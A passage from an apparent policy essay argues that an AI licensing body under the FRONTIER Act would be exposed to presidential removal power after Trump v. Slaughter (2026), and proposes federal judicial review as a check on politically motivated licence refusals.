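A developer that had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic might care less about these details than about who ran the office. Congress used to address that concern by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing good cause, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Court ruled for him. A body that grants and refuses AI licences would be doing the same sort of executive work, so Congress could not expect to protect its members from dismissal, and a president could replace an official who approved a critic's model.

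The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce rather than an independent regulator, and the secretary can overrule the department's own under secretary for AI security. The bill also requires private assessors for the largest developers. These assessors must be independent of the AI industry, but they are much less independent of the president because they need a licence from the under secretary. The bill gives them some protection by listing the grounds for revoking a licence, but a hostile official could apply those grounds strictly.

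Federal judges are the obvious alternative because they hold office for life. If the department had to persuade a judge before a refusal could last more than a few weeks, the president could not control the outcome even by replacing every official in the licensing office.
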